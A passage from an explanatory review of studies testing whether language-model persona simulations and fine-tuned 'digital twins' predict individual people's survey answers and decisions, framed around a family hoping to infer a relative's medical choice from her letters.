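Some survey answers are predictable from others because the questions mean nearly the same thing. Someone who agrees that automated cars are safe will probably also say they would trust one. A model could fill in a questionnaire quite well using such overlaps, without modeling the person any more deeply.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl compared Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small with a predictor that uses only this overlap. The predictor combines each question and possible answer into a sentence, then picks the answer whose sentence is closest in meaning to one the person has already endorsed. They used two surveys, one about automated vehicles and one about light electric vehicles. The language models and the predictor each received about 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers and predicted the rest.

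In the survey on automated vehicles, all three language models beat the simple predictor every time. In the other survey, none beat it with only 20% of the answers. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna beat it with 50%, and only Gemini did with 80%.

The data on automated vehicles are public, unlike the data on light electric vehicles. The public survey may have been in the language models' training data, or that data may have included more text about automated cars in general. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, but either would be a problem for Ruth's family, because their question is new and they have little evidence.

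### Giving simulated people opinions of their own

Simulated respondents can also follow their group too closely. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026, Pew Research Center) found that they tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. The Lithuanian audit found no such exaggeration on average. Switching a profile between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. The findings may differ because American politics offers stronger stereotypes.

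Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured political stereotyping in simulated responses to three American surveys. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol demographic profiles that included party and ideology. The simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, which they tested on one survey, showed the most stereotyping.

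Making the answers more random weakens these correlations, but it also makes the simulated people contradict themselves. With Qwen, the usual remedies cut test-retest reliability to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Real people disagree with their party on particular issues and still disagree when asked again.

Bang and colleagues therefore gave each simulated person lasting individual traits. A program randomly assigned each person a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and departures from the party line on particular issues. Those with less interest in politics departed from the party line more often. The researchers put these traits in the prompt, sharpened the model's answers to make them more consistent, and adjusted them to match published totals for each party.

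Bang and colleagues' method worked well with Qwen on a survey that real people had answered twice, ten days apart. The simulated people switched sides on 7.4% of questions, compared with 8.1% for real people and 15 to 18% for the other methods. Correlations between unrelated issues fell to 1.10 times the human level. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at equal reliability, theirs had the smallest error in correlations for both Qwen and Gemma on all three surveys, though this error was still larger than the error between two human samples.

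The gains were less clear with GPT-6.1-Sol, where the method beat plain demographic profiles when the researchers adjusted the answers to overall totals, but not when they adjusted them to party totals. Simulated people still overreacted to news stories. Stories about crime, terrorism and similar topics shifted real people's views on related spending by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift was 0.64 for Qwen's plain profiles and 0.39 to 0.48 for its profiles with quirks.

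The program draws the quirks at random, without using anyone's answers, so a simulated Ruth might become a traditionalist who ignores politics. The group becomes more lifelike even though the program has invented what makes each member distinctive. Bang and colleagues state that their method does not match individual respondents.

### Shuffling the predictions

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, make the general point with a thought experiment. If someone randomly reassigned a model's predictions among the people in a group, as in an identity swap, the group's result would stay the same. Here are five invented patients who faced the same operation:

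| Patient | Real decision | Prediction | Shuffled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Anna | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Ben | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Carla | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| David | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| **Share accepting** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Correct predictions** | | **5 of 5** | **1 of 5** |

Both sets of predictions match the group's 60% acceptance rate exactly, but the shuffled set is wrong about Ruth and three others. This shuffle does worse than average, but even the average over all possible shuffles, 2.6 correct out of 5, is below the 3 correct from predicting that everyone accepts.

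The same is true of an experiment if the shuffling stays within each condition. The average in each condition doesn't change, so neither does the treatment effect. More demanding group tests can't detect individual mismatches either. Shuffling whole questionnaires among people with identical demographic profiles would preserve the correlations between questions, the factor structure and the differences between demographic groups, so a model could pass tests of all three and still be wrong about Ruth.

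A model can also be wrong about the group but still informative about its members. Model B in the earlier example ranked three people correctly but placed them all too high.

To learn about individuals, a researcher has to compare each person's predicted answer with their actual answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this in their follow-up. Each of 31 models answered repeatedly for each of up to 30 employees, and they treated the repeated answers as a probability forecast. If a model chose "agree" in 15 of 20 runs, its forecast was a 75% chance of "agree". They scored these forecasts with a variant of the Brier score for graded scales and compared them with a baseline forecast based on how often other employees gave each answer.

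All 31 models did worse than those frequencies, with errors 41% to 104% larger, mostly because their repeated answers clustered too tightly. Correcting for this made the models roughly as accurate as the frequencies, but hardly more accurate. A regression trained on other employees' profiles and answers reduced the error by only 1%, so the eleven facts in each profile held little information about how a particular employee would answer. A richer record, such as the interviews and surveys that researchers use to build persona models of named individuals, might still allow better predictions.

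### Replacing human answers in an estimate

Even researchers who care only about group totals need some accuracy about individuals if they want to survey fewer people. Wang and colleagues call the relevant property statistical substitutability. Predictions can stand in for missing human answers if an estimate that combines them with a smaller human sample is valid and at least as precise as one from the full human sample:

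*variance (fewer human answers + predictions) ≤ variance (full human sample)*

The smaller human sample corrects the model's average error. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

*estimate = average prediction for many people + average of (real answer − prediction) for the people surveyed*

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of a large group of patients would accept an operation. Researchers survey 100 other patients from the same population. The model predicts 72% acceptance for them, but only 60% accept. The correction is 60 − 72 = −12 points, so the combined estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%.

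The correction removes the bias even if the model can't distinguish patients who will accept from those who won't. But the researchers could have reported the 60% from their survey without using the model. The combined estimate is more precise than the survey alone only if the model tends to predict acceptance for the patients who do accept. Otherwise, the predictions add noise, and it is best to give them no weight. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several estimators of this kind improve precision, and provides software for dividing a budget between human participants and predictions.

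Wang and colleagues give a simple upper limit on the benefit. If *ρ* is the correlation between predictions and real answers across people, then with unlimited predictions:

*largest possible reduction in variance = ρ²*

In an experiment, they first subtract each condition's average from both the answers and the predictions, much as Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean. Replacing a tenth of the human sample requires *ρ*² above 0.10, or a correlation above about 0.32.

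They applied this to twelve experiments in Twin-2K-500, using existing predictions that GPT-4.1-mini had made from participants' survey records. The median correlation was 0.028, and ten of the twelve were below 0.10. One experiment on framing tested whether people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The real effect was 0.76 standard deviations and the simulated effect was 0.94, which counts as a successful replication by the usual standard. But the correlation across people was 0.003, so the predictions contained almost no information about who would answer above or below the average for their condition.

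The strongest correlation was 0.26, in an experiment where the simulated effect pointed in the wrong direction. A correlation of that size would reduce the variance by at most 6.7%, about as much as surveying 7% more people. For each experiment, Wang and colleagues also ran 500 simulations of a study that had fallen 10% short of its planned sample. At the original sample sizes, the predictions never made up for the missing respondents.

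Many of those experiments had no obvious connection to the participants' records, so the researchers added a study where a participant's party was plainly relevant, in which Democrats and Republicans had estimated how negatively the other party viewed them. The correlations were higher, but the largest reduction in variance was still only 6.9%. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation across people, 0.22, while Qwen3.8-27B came closest to the real differences between the parties. Choosing a model by its group results would therefore not have selected the one that best distinguished between individuals.

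## How well do models built from interviews and surveys predict one person's answers?

Age, job and party are a poor guide to how one person will answer a question. Several teams have built persona models from richer records, such as hours of interview or hundreds of survey answers, and compared each model's predictions with its own human's answers. Their results vary widely. In one study, the best models matched people's answers 92% as well as the people matched their own answers when they were asked again two weeks later. In another, the correlation between predictions and answers averaged about 0.2. The results differ partly because the teams scored predictions differently, but mainly because the models had to answer different kinds of questions.

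### Two hours of interview

Park and colleagues published the first version of their study in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. In its best-known result, simulations built from interviews matched people's answers on the General Social Survey 85% as well as people matched their own. The latest version has a new title, a newer base model and a stricter test.

The team took its interview script from the American Voices Project, an existing study of life in the United States, to avoid tailoring the interview to the tests. The automated interviewer asked for the participant's life story, then about family, work, health, money, religion and politics, adding about 80 follow-up questions of its own. The 1,052 participants then filled in the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for money, and took part in five published experiments.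 Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

The table gives exact agreement on 150 survey questions, with normalised accuracy in brackets.

| Information given to the model | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, ideology and party | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| A short self-description | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
| Answers to other survey questions | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
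| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

The 0.83 for GPT-4o with an interview corresponds to the original 85%. The figure probably fell because the team dropped 27 survey questions that were worded almost the same as interview questions, such as whether the participant is married. With Claude Opus 5.5, dropping them lowered the interview simulation's accuracy from 72.4% to 69.4%.

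Replacing GPT-4o with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 raised every score by about four points, including the score for demographics alone. Adding the interview to demographics improved the score by a similar amount with both models, 9.4 points with GPT-4o and 9.0 with Claude Opus 5.5. The newer model is better at guessing how Americans in a given demographic group answer surveys, but on this evidence it is no better at using information about the individual.

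Models given a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves predicted no better than models given five demographic facts, and neither did much better than predicting the most common answer for everyone. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, so the interviews did not have to be long. Ruth's six hours of recordings are probably enough for questions like these, if they cover the right subjects.

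The scores in the table compare predictions with answers from the first round, when participants also gave the survey answers that went into the prompt. Scored against the answers participants gave two weeks later, the best simulation's accuracy drops from 72.8% to 70.7%, which would lower its normalised accuracy from 0.92 to about 0.89. Simulations with only survey answers lost 1.6 points, those with only an interview lost 0.9, and those with only demographics lost almost nothing. This is probably because a passing mood affects many of a person's answers on the same day, so a model that has seen some of them can predict the others slightly better than it could predict answers from another day. Ruth's family could not count on that advantage, because her letters and her operation are years apart.

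### What the models had already seen

Researchers call a question "held out" when they hide the person's answer to it from the model. The difficulty of the test depends on what other information about the person the model is given. For each survey question, Park and colleagues removed only the answer to that question. For example, a model predicting whether someone thought sex before marriage was wrong was given the same person's view on sex between 14- to 16-year-olds. They were stricter with the personality questionnaire, removing every question about the trait they were predicting.

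The interviews also overlap with the survey, even without the 27 near-duplicates. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and judge whether each one contained that participant's survey answers. The transcripts stated 10.5% of the answers and implied another 31%. For instance, a participant who mentioned being on disability benefits for 17 years had effectively answered a question about having a supervisor at work. Transcripts stated or implied 70% of the answers about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes.

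On questions whose answers the transcripts neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview simulation was still about five points more accurate than the demographic one. The interviews therefore helped the model predict answers they didn't directly hint at, though less than the overall gain of nine points suggests. Even a long interview may contain little evidence about whether Ruth would accept a dangerous operation, because that choice is more like a moral attitude than a fact about her job.

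The economic games had almost no overlap with the interviews. In one game, participants divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In another, they could send money to a partner, knowing it would triple but the partner might return nothing. The other games tested whether they would return money, contribute to a common pool or cooperate with a partner. No transcript contained a statement of how the participant would play, and Claude Opus 5.5 found grounds for inferring their choices in only 5.5% of cases.

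Here, using participants' interview and survey answers did not improve accuracy. Predictions based on both missed by an average of 29% of the range of possible choices, compared with 27% using demographics alone and 28% when predicting the sample average for everyone. Participants' own choices moved by 21% between the two rounds. The newer base model didn't help either, as the interview simulation's average error was about 28% with both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5.

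The record did help slightly with telling people apart. Within a game, the interview simulation's choices correlated with participants' choices at 0.11, compared with 0.04 for demographics. People are less consistent in these games than in surveys: a subsample of 200 repeated their game choices only 53% of the time, compared with 80% for their survey answers. But adjusting for this inconsistency raises the correlation only from 0.11 to 0.19.

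### Holding out a whole kind of task

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Twin-2K-500* by holding out whole kinds of task. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four sessions early in 2025, asking more than 500 questions, including repeats. The survey covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. It also included 16 classic experiments on how people judge and choose, and a study asking whether participants would buy 40 products at given prices. The fourth session repeated the experiments and the pricing study. The researchers held out both and built each persona model from the remaining answers.

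Using GPT-4.1-mini, the persona models reached 71.7% accuracy on the held-out tasks, on a score that gives credit for near misses. Participants' own consistency on a retest was 81.7%, so the models' normalised accuracy was about 88%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% when normalised the same way. The persona models therefore covered a little over half the distance from random guessing to participants' own consistency. Ahn and colleagues later found that predicting the average answer for everyone did better than the persona models. Changing the model or the prompt made little difference, as a dozen variants, one of them fine-tuned, all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

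Toubia and colleagues also checked whether the persona models as a group reproduced the known results of the experiments. Participants showed 15 of the 16 effects, and the persona models fully reproduced eight of these.

One of the failures resembles Ruth's choice. Participants imagined a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the persona models did. At least 41% of the persona models therefore accepted a vaccine that their human had refused.

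A "yes" from one of these models was almost worthless as evidence that the participant had accepted. Overall, 55% of participants accepted, while 96% of the models' answers were "yes". Even if every "no" was correct, only 55 of the 96 participants in every 100 whose models answered "yes" would have accepted, which is 57%. A "yes" could therefore raise the estimated chance that a participant had accepted by two points at most. If Ruth's persona model were just as likely to accept risky treatments, her family would learn very little from its "yes".

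### The same people in 19 new studies

Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for new studies, for a comparison published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them took part in at least one of 19 studies, on subjects including sharing news articles, online privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, which kept them from picking the favourable ones afterwards. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's full survey record and asked it the same questions participants had answered in the new studies.

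| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and preferences to a person's demographics raised the model's accuracy by 0.002, a difference that chance could easily explain. The extra answers did improve the correlation between predicted and actual answers, so the model ranked people somewhat better. That correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but usually weak. It tended to be lower for political questions and for questions where one answer makes a person look good.

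Dividing the accuracy of 0.748 by 0.817, the participants' consistency in Twin-2K-500, would give a normalised accuracy of 92% for these studies. But by the same calculation, GPT-4.1 gets 90% without any information about the person, and random answers get 77%. The 0.817 also comes from the experiments and the pricing study that participants had completed twice, not from the 19 new studies.

Park's best simulation also has a normalised accuracy of 92%, but on a stricter measure. It counts only exact agreement, with no credit for near misses, so random guessing reaches only 44% of participants' consistency on Park's survey questions. Demographics alone reach about 77%, compared with 91% in the 19 studies. The personal record therefore adds about 15 points in Park's study and almost none in the 19 studies.

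### A German panel with a correlation of 0.59

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built persona models from data collected for other purposes by the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984. For each of 500 participants, they gave language models up to 766 answers from the 2023 survey data and had the models predict 183 others. They tried 60 set-ups, varying the base model, the amount of information, its format, and whether the model reasoned before answering.

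Of the 60 results, the highest accuracy was 78.8%, with Gemma 4, and the highest correlation was 0.590, with Qwen 3. Each of the three base models, averaged over its 20 set-ups, had an accuracy between 68% and 73% and a correlation between 0.39 and 0.43.

Even those averages are about twice the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found. Both teams used the same formula, calculating the correlation across people for each question and then averaging over questions, so the difference probably comes from the questions themselves. Kinzinger and Hartmann held out a random fifth of the questionnaire, so most held-out questions were closely related to questions whose answers were in the prompt. They removed near-duplicates, but a model given someone's occupation, working hours and household income can still make a good guess at their pay. Many of the 183 questions were about migration, housing, employment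 and income, and only about seven were about attitudes, values or personality.

The results from models given little information support this explanation. With only 38 basic facts about each person, the models reached correlations between 0.25 and 0.36, higher than GPT-4.1 reached with a person's full record in the 19 studies.

Two other features may have pushed the correlation up. The panel includes many refugees and other migrants, and a model can rank people more easily when their circumstances differ widely. Both teams also averaged correlations using the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 and so gives extra weight to very high correlations. For example, correlations of 0.95 and 0.10 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a Fisher average of 0.75. A few factual questions that the models predicted almost perfectly could therefore raise the overall figure a lot, whereas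 studies of opinions are unlikely to contain such questions.

Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest instead that the panel's questions provide more information about individuals than the personality and reasoning tests in Twin-2K-500. This may also be true, but their experiment can't separate the effect of informative records from that of easy test questions, because the records and test questions came from the same questionnaire.

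The personal information clearly helped. In one set-up with Qwen 3, the full record raised accuracy by 10.8 points over a prompt with no information about the person, compared with 1.4 points in the 19 studies. The extra answers helped most where a generic guess failed. Going from basic facts to the full record added 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions and 2.2 points on the easiest third.

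### Raw answers or a summary

Kinzinger and Hartmann also compared giving a model the person's past questions and answers word for word with giving it a narrative summary that a language model had written from them. With the full record, the word-for-word version gave higher accuracy for every base model, with or without reasoning. The gain ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen 3 to 9.8 points for Ministral 3. The correlation hardly changed on average.

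The summaries lost accuracy because they left out how strongly people felt. One woman had chosen the lowest of six options, "does not apply at all", for a statement about being annoyed when others take her attention away. In her summary, this was reduced to a statement that she does not react with annoyance. That isn't enough information for a model to predict whether she would choose the lowest option or the one next to it.

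The other teams found the same tendency or no difference. In Twin-2K-500, summaries scored 68.0% and full records 71.7%. When Park and colleagues turned their interviews into bullet points, the score fell by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the models relied more on what people said than on how they said it. Peng and colleagues found that a summary worked about as well as the full record when it kept numerical detail, such as how a person's personality scores compared with other people's.

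It would be better for Ruth's family to keep her own words in the prompt where they fit, because "She disliked hospitals" could summarise either a letter complaining about the food or one vowing never to enter a hospital again.

### Builders and critics

Toubia, Gui, Peng and Merlau co-wrote papers on both sides of this dispute. Twin-2K-500 called its first results encouraging, while the 19-study comparison warned that anyone using digital twins risks basing important decisions on "an illusion of personalization". Park and colleagues claim that rich records make simulations of specific people more accurate, but not that simulations can replace human participants. Kinzinger and Hartmann go further and conclude that any firm with a varied panel of customer answers can build digital twins.

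Five of the paper's authors have a financial interest in such simulations. Park and two others founded Simile, a start-up that sells them, a fourth owns a share of it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. The team designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before either company was founded, but revised the paper afterwards.

Peng and colleagues criticized the first version of Park's study because its data were private, readers could not tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions, and it calculated correlations across questions within each person instead of across people. The latest version measures the overlap and reports both kinds of correlation. Academic researchers can apply for access to the survey answers and the simulations' predictions, but the interviews remain private.

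The choice of metric explains part of the disagreement. The interview simulation's headline correlation on the personality questionnaire is 0.83, but this compares the five traits within each person. The correlation across people is 0.56. Personal information also looks more valuable when predictions are scored by exact agreement than when near misses get partial credit. If extra information moves a prediction on a five-point scale from "agree" to the correct "strongly agree", exact agreement rises from 0 to 1, while the partial-credit score rises only from 0.75 to 1. This difference in scoring must explain some of the contrast between Park's gain of 12 points over demographics and Peng's gain of 0.2 points.

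But the results still differ widely when the metric is the same. All the correlations below are ordinary ones, calculated across people within each question, game or trait and then averaged.

| Task | Model and record | Correlation across people | Participants' own retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games, Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, interview | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 19 new studies, Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1, survey answers | 0.20 | Not measured |
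| Personality traits, Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, interview | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| German household survey, Kinzinger and Hartmann | Qwen 3, survey answers, best set-up | 0.59 | Not measured |
| Six numerical survey questions, Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, interview | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Three of the five rows come from the same people, interviews and base model, and their values range from 0.11 to 0.67. The critics' 0.20 falls within that range, so it doesn't contradict Park's results, and a difference in the task alone could produce it.

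There is also direct evidence that the questions in the 19 studies were hard to predict from the records. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to each new question, an advantage the persona models didn't have. Even with answers from 650 people and each person's full survey record, its correlation stayed below 0.29. A better language model might get closer to that figure or pass it, but nothing in these results suggests it would reach 0.6.

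The same comparison is a reason to use persona models. In the 19 studies, they ranked people about as well as a statistical model trained on 180 participants' answers to the question. In Park's study, the interview simulation was about as accurate as a statistical model trained on 200 participants' answers. When nobody has been asked a question, there are no answers to train a statistical model on, but a persona model can still make a modestly accurate prediction.

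Neither team has tested whether an interview would have done better in the 19 studies than hundreds of survey answers did. The Twin-2K-500 participants were not interviewed, and Park's participants mostly answered an established survey. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews help in unfamiliar situations because people bring up things that no questionnaire covers. Their economic games come closest to testing this idea, and the interviews barely helped in them.

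## Does a model trained on someone's writings predict their choices?

Interview-based models are built from people's answers to an interviewer's questions. Few people ever sit for a two-hour interview, but many, like Ruth, leave a large body of writing. Her family hopes that her forty years of letters contain enough to settle a question nobody asked her.

There is little evidence that a model trained on someone's writings can predict their choices. Most experiments with personal writing have tested whether a model sounds like its author, and very few have checked its predictions against what the author later did.

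### What people leave out of their letters

Ruth chose what to write about. If she described one terrible night in hospital and none of her ten uneventful visits, her letters would give a model trained on them a skewed picture of her experience. She also wrote for particular readers. When she told an anxious sister not to worry about a hip replacement, she was comforting her and may have thought the operation was a bad idea.

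People also tend to write down a decision after making it, without the reasoning. "I've decided to stay in the house" records the outcome, but not what else Ruth considered or how close she came to leaving. Another woman might write the same sentence even though she would have moved at once for a flat with a garden. To predict what either would do when the options change, a model needs information about what each was willing to give up, which the sentence doesn't contain.

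Protecting privacy can also leave gaps in the training data. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the lead author built a persona model of himself from an archive of 434,085 messages, of which he had sent only 39%. He first removed sensitive conversations, which protected his friends' privacy but probably excluded many discussions of illness, money and family quarrels.

Letters have one advantage over a questionnaire, which is that they can record choices in which the writer gave something up. If Ruth once turned down a better job to stay near her mother, and wrote about it that week, her letter is better evidence of her priorities than a tick beside "family is important to me". The value of her archive depends heavily on how many such letters it holds.

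### What fine-tuning rewards

Because fine-tuning rewards matching a person's wording, it favours habits over decisions, and the training formula shows how strongly. Training raises the probability of the person's real texts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If *x* is the letter Ruth was answering and *y₁, y₂, …* are the tokens of her reply, training maximises this sum over all her replies:

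*Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)*

Every token has the same weight in the sum of log probabilities. Suppose Ruth declines an invitation in twenty words, and only "can't" states her decision. If training raises the probability of ten habitual words from 0.2 to 0.4 each, the sum grows by 10 × ln 2, or 6.9. Raising the probability of "can't" from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only ln 1.8, or 0.59. Learning her habits therefore raises the sum about twelve times as much as learning her decision.

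The training objective does reward judgment a little. To predict the words after "so I told the surgeon", a model has to predict, to some extent, what Ruth would tell a surgeon. But such passages are rare, and proposals to fine-tune on a patient's digital records face the same problem.

A model can also learn a person's voice from little data. Shi and colleagues found that after training on only 500 examples, a small open model passed as the person about as often as the best prompted model did. However, their fine-tuned models sometimes switched topic or opinion in the middle of a conversation. The researchers suspect that this comes from real message histories, where people react to events outside the chat. If the training data includes a change of opinion but not the event that caused it, the model may learn to imitate such changes as part of how the person talks.

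### Picking out the real Daniel Dennett

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes an early experiment that fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote mainly about consciousness and free will. The researchers asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. They then asked 425 people to pick out Dennett's answers.

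The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer out of five 51% of the time. Random guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were close to chance. If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39% of the time, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 is roughly 0.51.

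The 51% figure comes from GPT-3, which is now several generations old, so it may not reflect how current models would do. Repeating the test with a newer model would still measure only whether readers can tell one genuine passage from four imitations. The judges could not question the model, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that this was not a Turing test. Nobody scored whether the model took Dennett's side of each question. Some of its answers were in his style but contradicted his views, and such an answer could still fool a judge, while one that stated his view correctly could fail because of a superficial flaw.

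Dennett was also an unusually favourable subject because he had spent decades publishing the reasons for his opinions. Even so, his family could not have used a perfect imitation of his views on free will to predict whether he would accept heart surgery.

### Friends and strangers

Private messages are closer to what Ruth left. Guo and colleagues built the Individual Turing Test on one volunteer's message archive. The volunteer answered thirty small-talk questions and thirty about opinions and preferences. The researchers tested fine-tuning, retrieval, the two combined, and a memory system called A-Mem with and without fine-tuning. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the answers.

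Friends and strangers disagreed about which systems were best. Strangers preferred replies from A-Mem without fine-tuning to the volunteer's own, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. Friends ranked the same system among the worst. They ranked fine-tuning with retrieval above retrieval alone 69% of the time and above fine-tuning alone 61% of the time. The study had one volunteer and twelve judges, so the exact figures may not apply to other people, but a developer who tested only with strangers would have picked the wrong system.

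Even friends may not reliably judge whether a model gives the answer the person would give. Asked about big cities versus smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities. A-Mem without fine-tuning also leaned towards big cities, with some hedging, but friends gave it the worst average rank of the five systems, 3.67. The fine-tuned model avoided choosing by saying that both had their appeal, and it ranked better, at 3.33. This is a single example and the gap is small, but the answer that friends ranked last would have been more useful for predicting where the volunteer would move.

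Guo and colleagues also varied how much history their best system received. Adding older messages, up to about eight years' worth, increased the overlap between its replies and the volunteer's real wording. Beyond that, the overlap levelled off and dipped slightly. Word overlap can't show whether someone still holds an old conviction, but the result gives Ruth's family a reason not to assume that all forty years of letters will help.

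Interviews by Wellyanto and colleagues suggest why voice matters so much. In an all-human version of their game, people chatted with a friend and with a second friend who was imitating the first, then tried to tell which was which. Most groups relied on word choice, spelling and emoji habits, and signs of diligence or sociability. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, perhaps because a ten-minute chat about rescuing an elephant gives people little reason to express them. Participants identified the friend correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, slightly more than the 15 expected by chance.

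When the imitator was a model, some judges noticed that it overused emojis. One noticed that the model let an insult pass when the real man would have pushed back, which is closer to a difference in character. The model may have let it pass partly because it was instructed to stay on topic.

### Fooling a judge and matching a person

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) offers a framework for "personality clones" that helps sort out these results. It separates fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness, since a fictional character can be perfectly human-like without resembling any real person. The third property, individuality, is whether a system behaves as though it has something of its own to lose.

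Brunet defines resemblance relative to a judge and a test, and treats a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different measuring instruments. For a choice between two candidates, the score is:

*indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × judge's accuracy − 1|*

A model scores 1 if judges are right half the time and 0 if they are always right. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, friends picked the real man over his model in 65% of rounds, so the model scores 0.70. In the all-human games, judges were right 57% of the time, so a friend doing an impression scores 0.87. The samples are too small to show that the friends were better imitators than the model. Even a reliable 0.87 would not justify letting the friend choose the man's medical treatment.

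For fidelity over long periods, Brunet proposes estimating the probability of each response given the person's history and the situation, which is much closer to what Ruth's family needs. A researcher would estimate these probabilities with repeated questions and compare the model's errors with the person's own variability. Brunet also calls it a category error to compare a clone's behaviour with what the person did six months later, since the person might not do the same thing again.

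A single outcome is noisy, but real decisions provide no other kind of evidence, and scoring many outcomes is a fair way to test a set of probability forecasts. Brunet's proposal includes scoring rules of this kind, but it is a research plan without results. Brunet knows of no study in which judges interacted with a clone for weeks or months.

### Predicting 100 purchases

Li, Wei and Wang (2025), in *Predicting Behaviors with Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Digital Twins of Consumers*, scored models on real decisions made after the training texts were written. They chose 304 Amazon customers who had each written at least 400 reviews, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each customer's reviews, holding back the latest 50. Each model then predicted whether its customer would buy each of 100 products. Half were the products in the held-back reviews, and half were random products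 missing from the customer's purchase history. The models could look up details such as price and ratings.

They were right 86% of the time. The base model scored 54% without fine-tuning, or 62% when it could look up the product details.

Those are weak baselines. Always answering "no" would have scored 50%, and the base model came close to this. Even with product details, it recognised only 29% of the real purchases, while the fine-tuned models recognised 75%. Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer "yes" more often, which doesn't require knowing anything about the particular customer.

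The random products are a bigger problem, because the customers had not considered and rejected them, and had probably never seen most of them. As a made-up example, suppose that 90% of a customer's later purchases are in her usual categories, such as clothing and kitchenware, but only 15% of random products are. A rule that predicts a purchase whenever the category matches would be right for 90% of the purchases and 85% of the random products, or 87.5% on average. It would beat the fine-tuned models without using any information about which products she prefers within a category.

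Li and colleagues included each customer's usual categories in the prompt, but they did not test how well those categories alone would predict the customer's choices. One of their results counts slightly against category matching as the explanation. Category matching should work less well for people who buy many kinds of things, but the models were almost as accurate for those customers as for others. However, the customers' reviews covered fewer than four categories on average, so the test included little variety.

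The 86% should therefore be compared with the result from a rule that uses only product categories, and with the model's result when identities are swapped between customers who shop in the same categories. An even better test would replace the random products with close alternatives, such as other sweaters the customer looked at that day but didn't buy.

The test also makes the models look better than they would in practice, because half the products in it had been bought, and people buy far less than half of what they see. The models wrongly predicted a purchase for about 3% of the unbought products. If a customer bought one product in every hundred, only about one in five of the models' purchase predictions would be right.

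High accuracy also required many examples per customer. Accuracy was 55% for customers with 50 to 100 reviews and 83% for those with 301 to 400. Each review recorded an earlier purchase, so the models learned from hundreds of choices of the same kind as those they had to predict, whereas Ruth's archive contains no choices about major surgery.

### Votes and interest rates

Very few studies fine-tune a language model on one person's texts and then test it on that person's real later decisions, and none appear to do so for grave personal decisions. The closest work is on public officials, who leave both texts and a record of their decisions.

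Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, used GPT-4o mini to build personas of 17 of the 19 members of the committee that sets US interest rates. The model was not fine-tuned, but it could retrieve passages from each member's speeches, testimony and meeting transcripts. They gave the personas current inflation and unemployment figures, measured how far the answers leaned towards raising or cutting rates, and combined the results into an index. For 2022 to 2025, a simple classifier based on the index predicted 69% of the committee's decisions to raise, hold or cut, against a base rate of 47%. At eight meetings a year, that is about 22 of 32 decisions, compared with 15 at the base rate.

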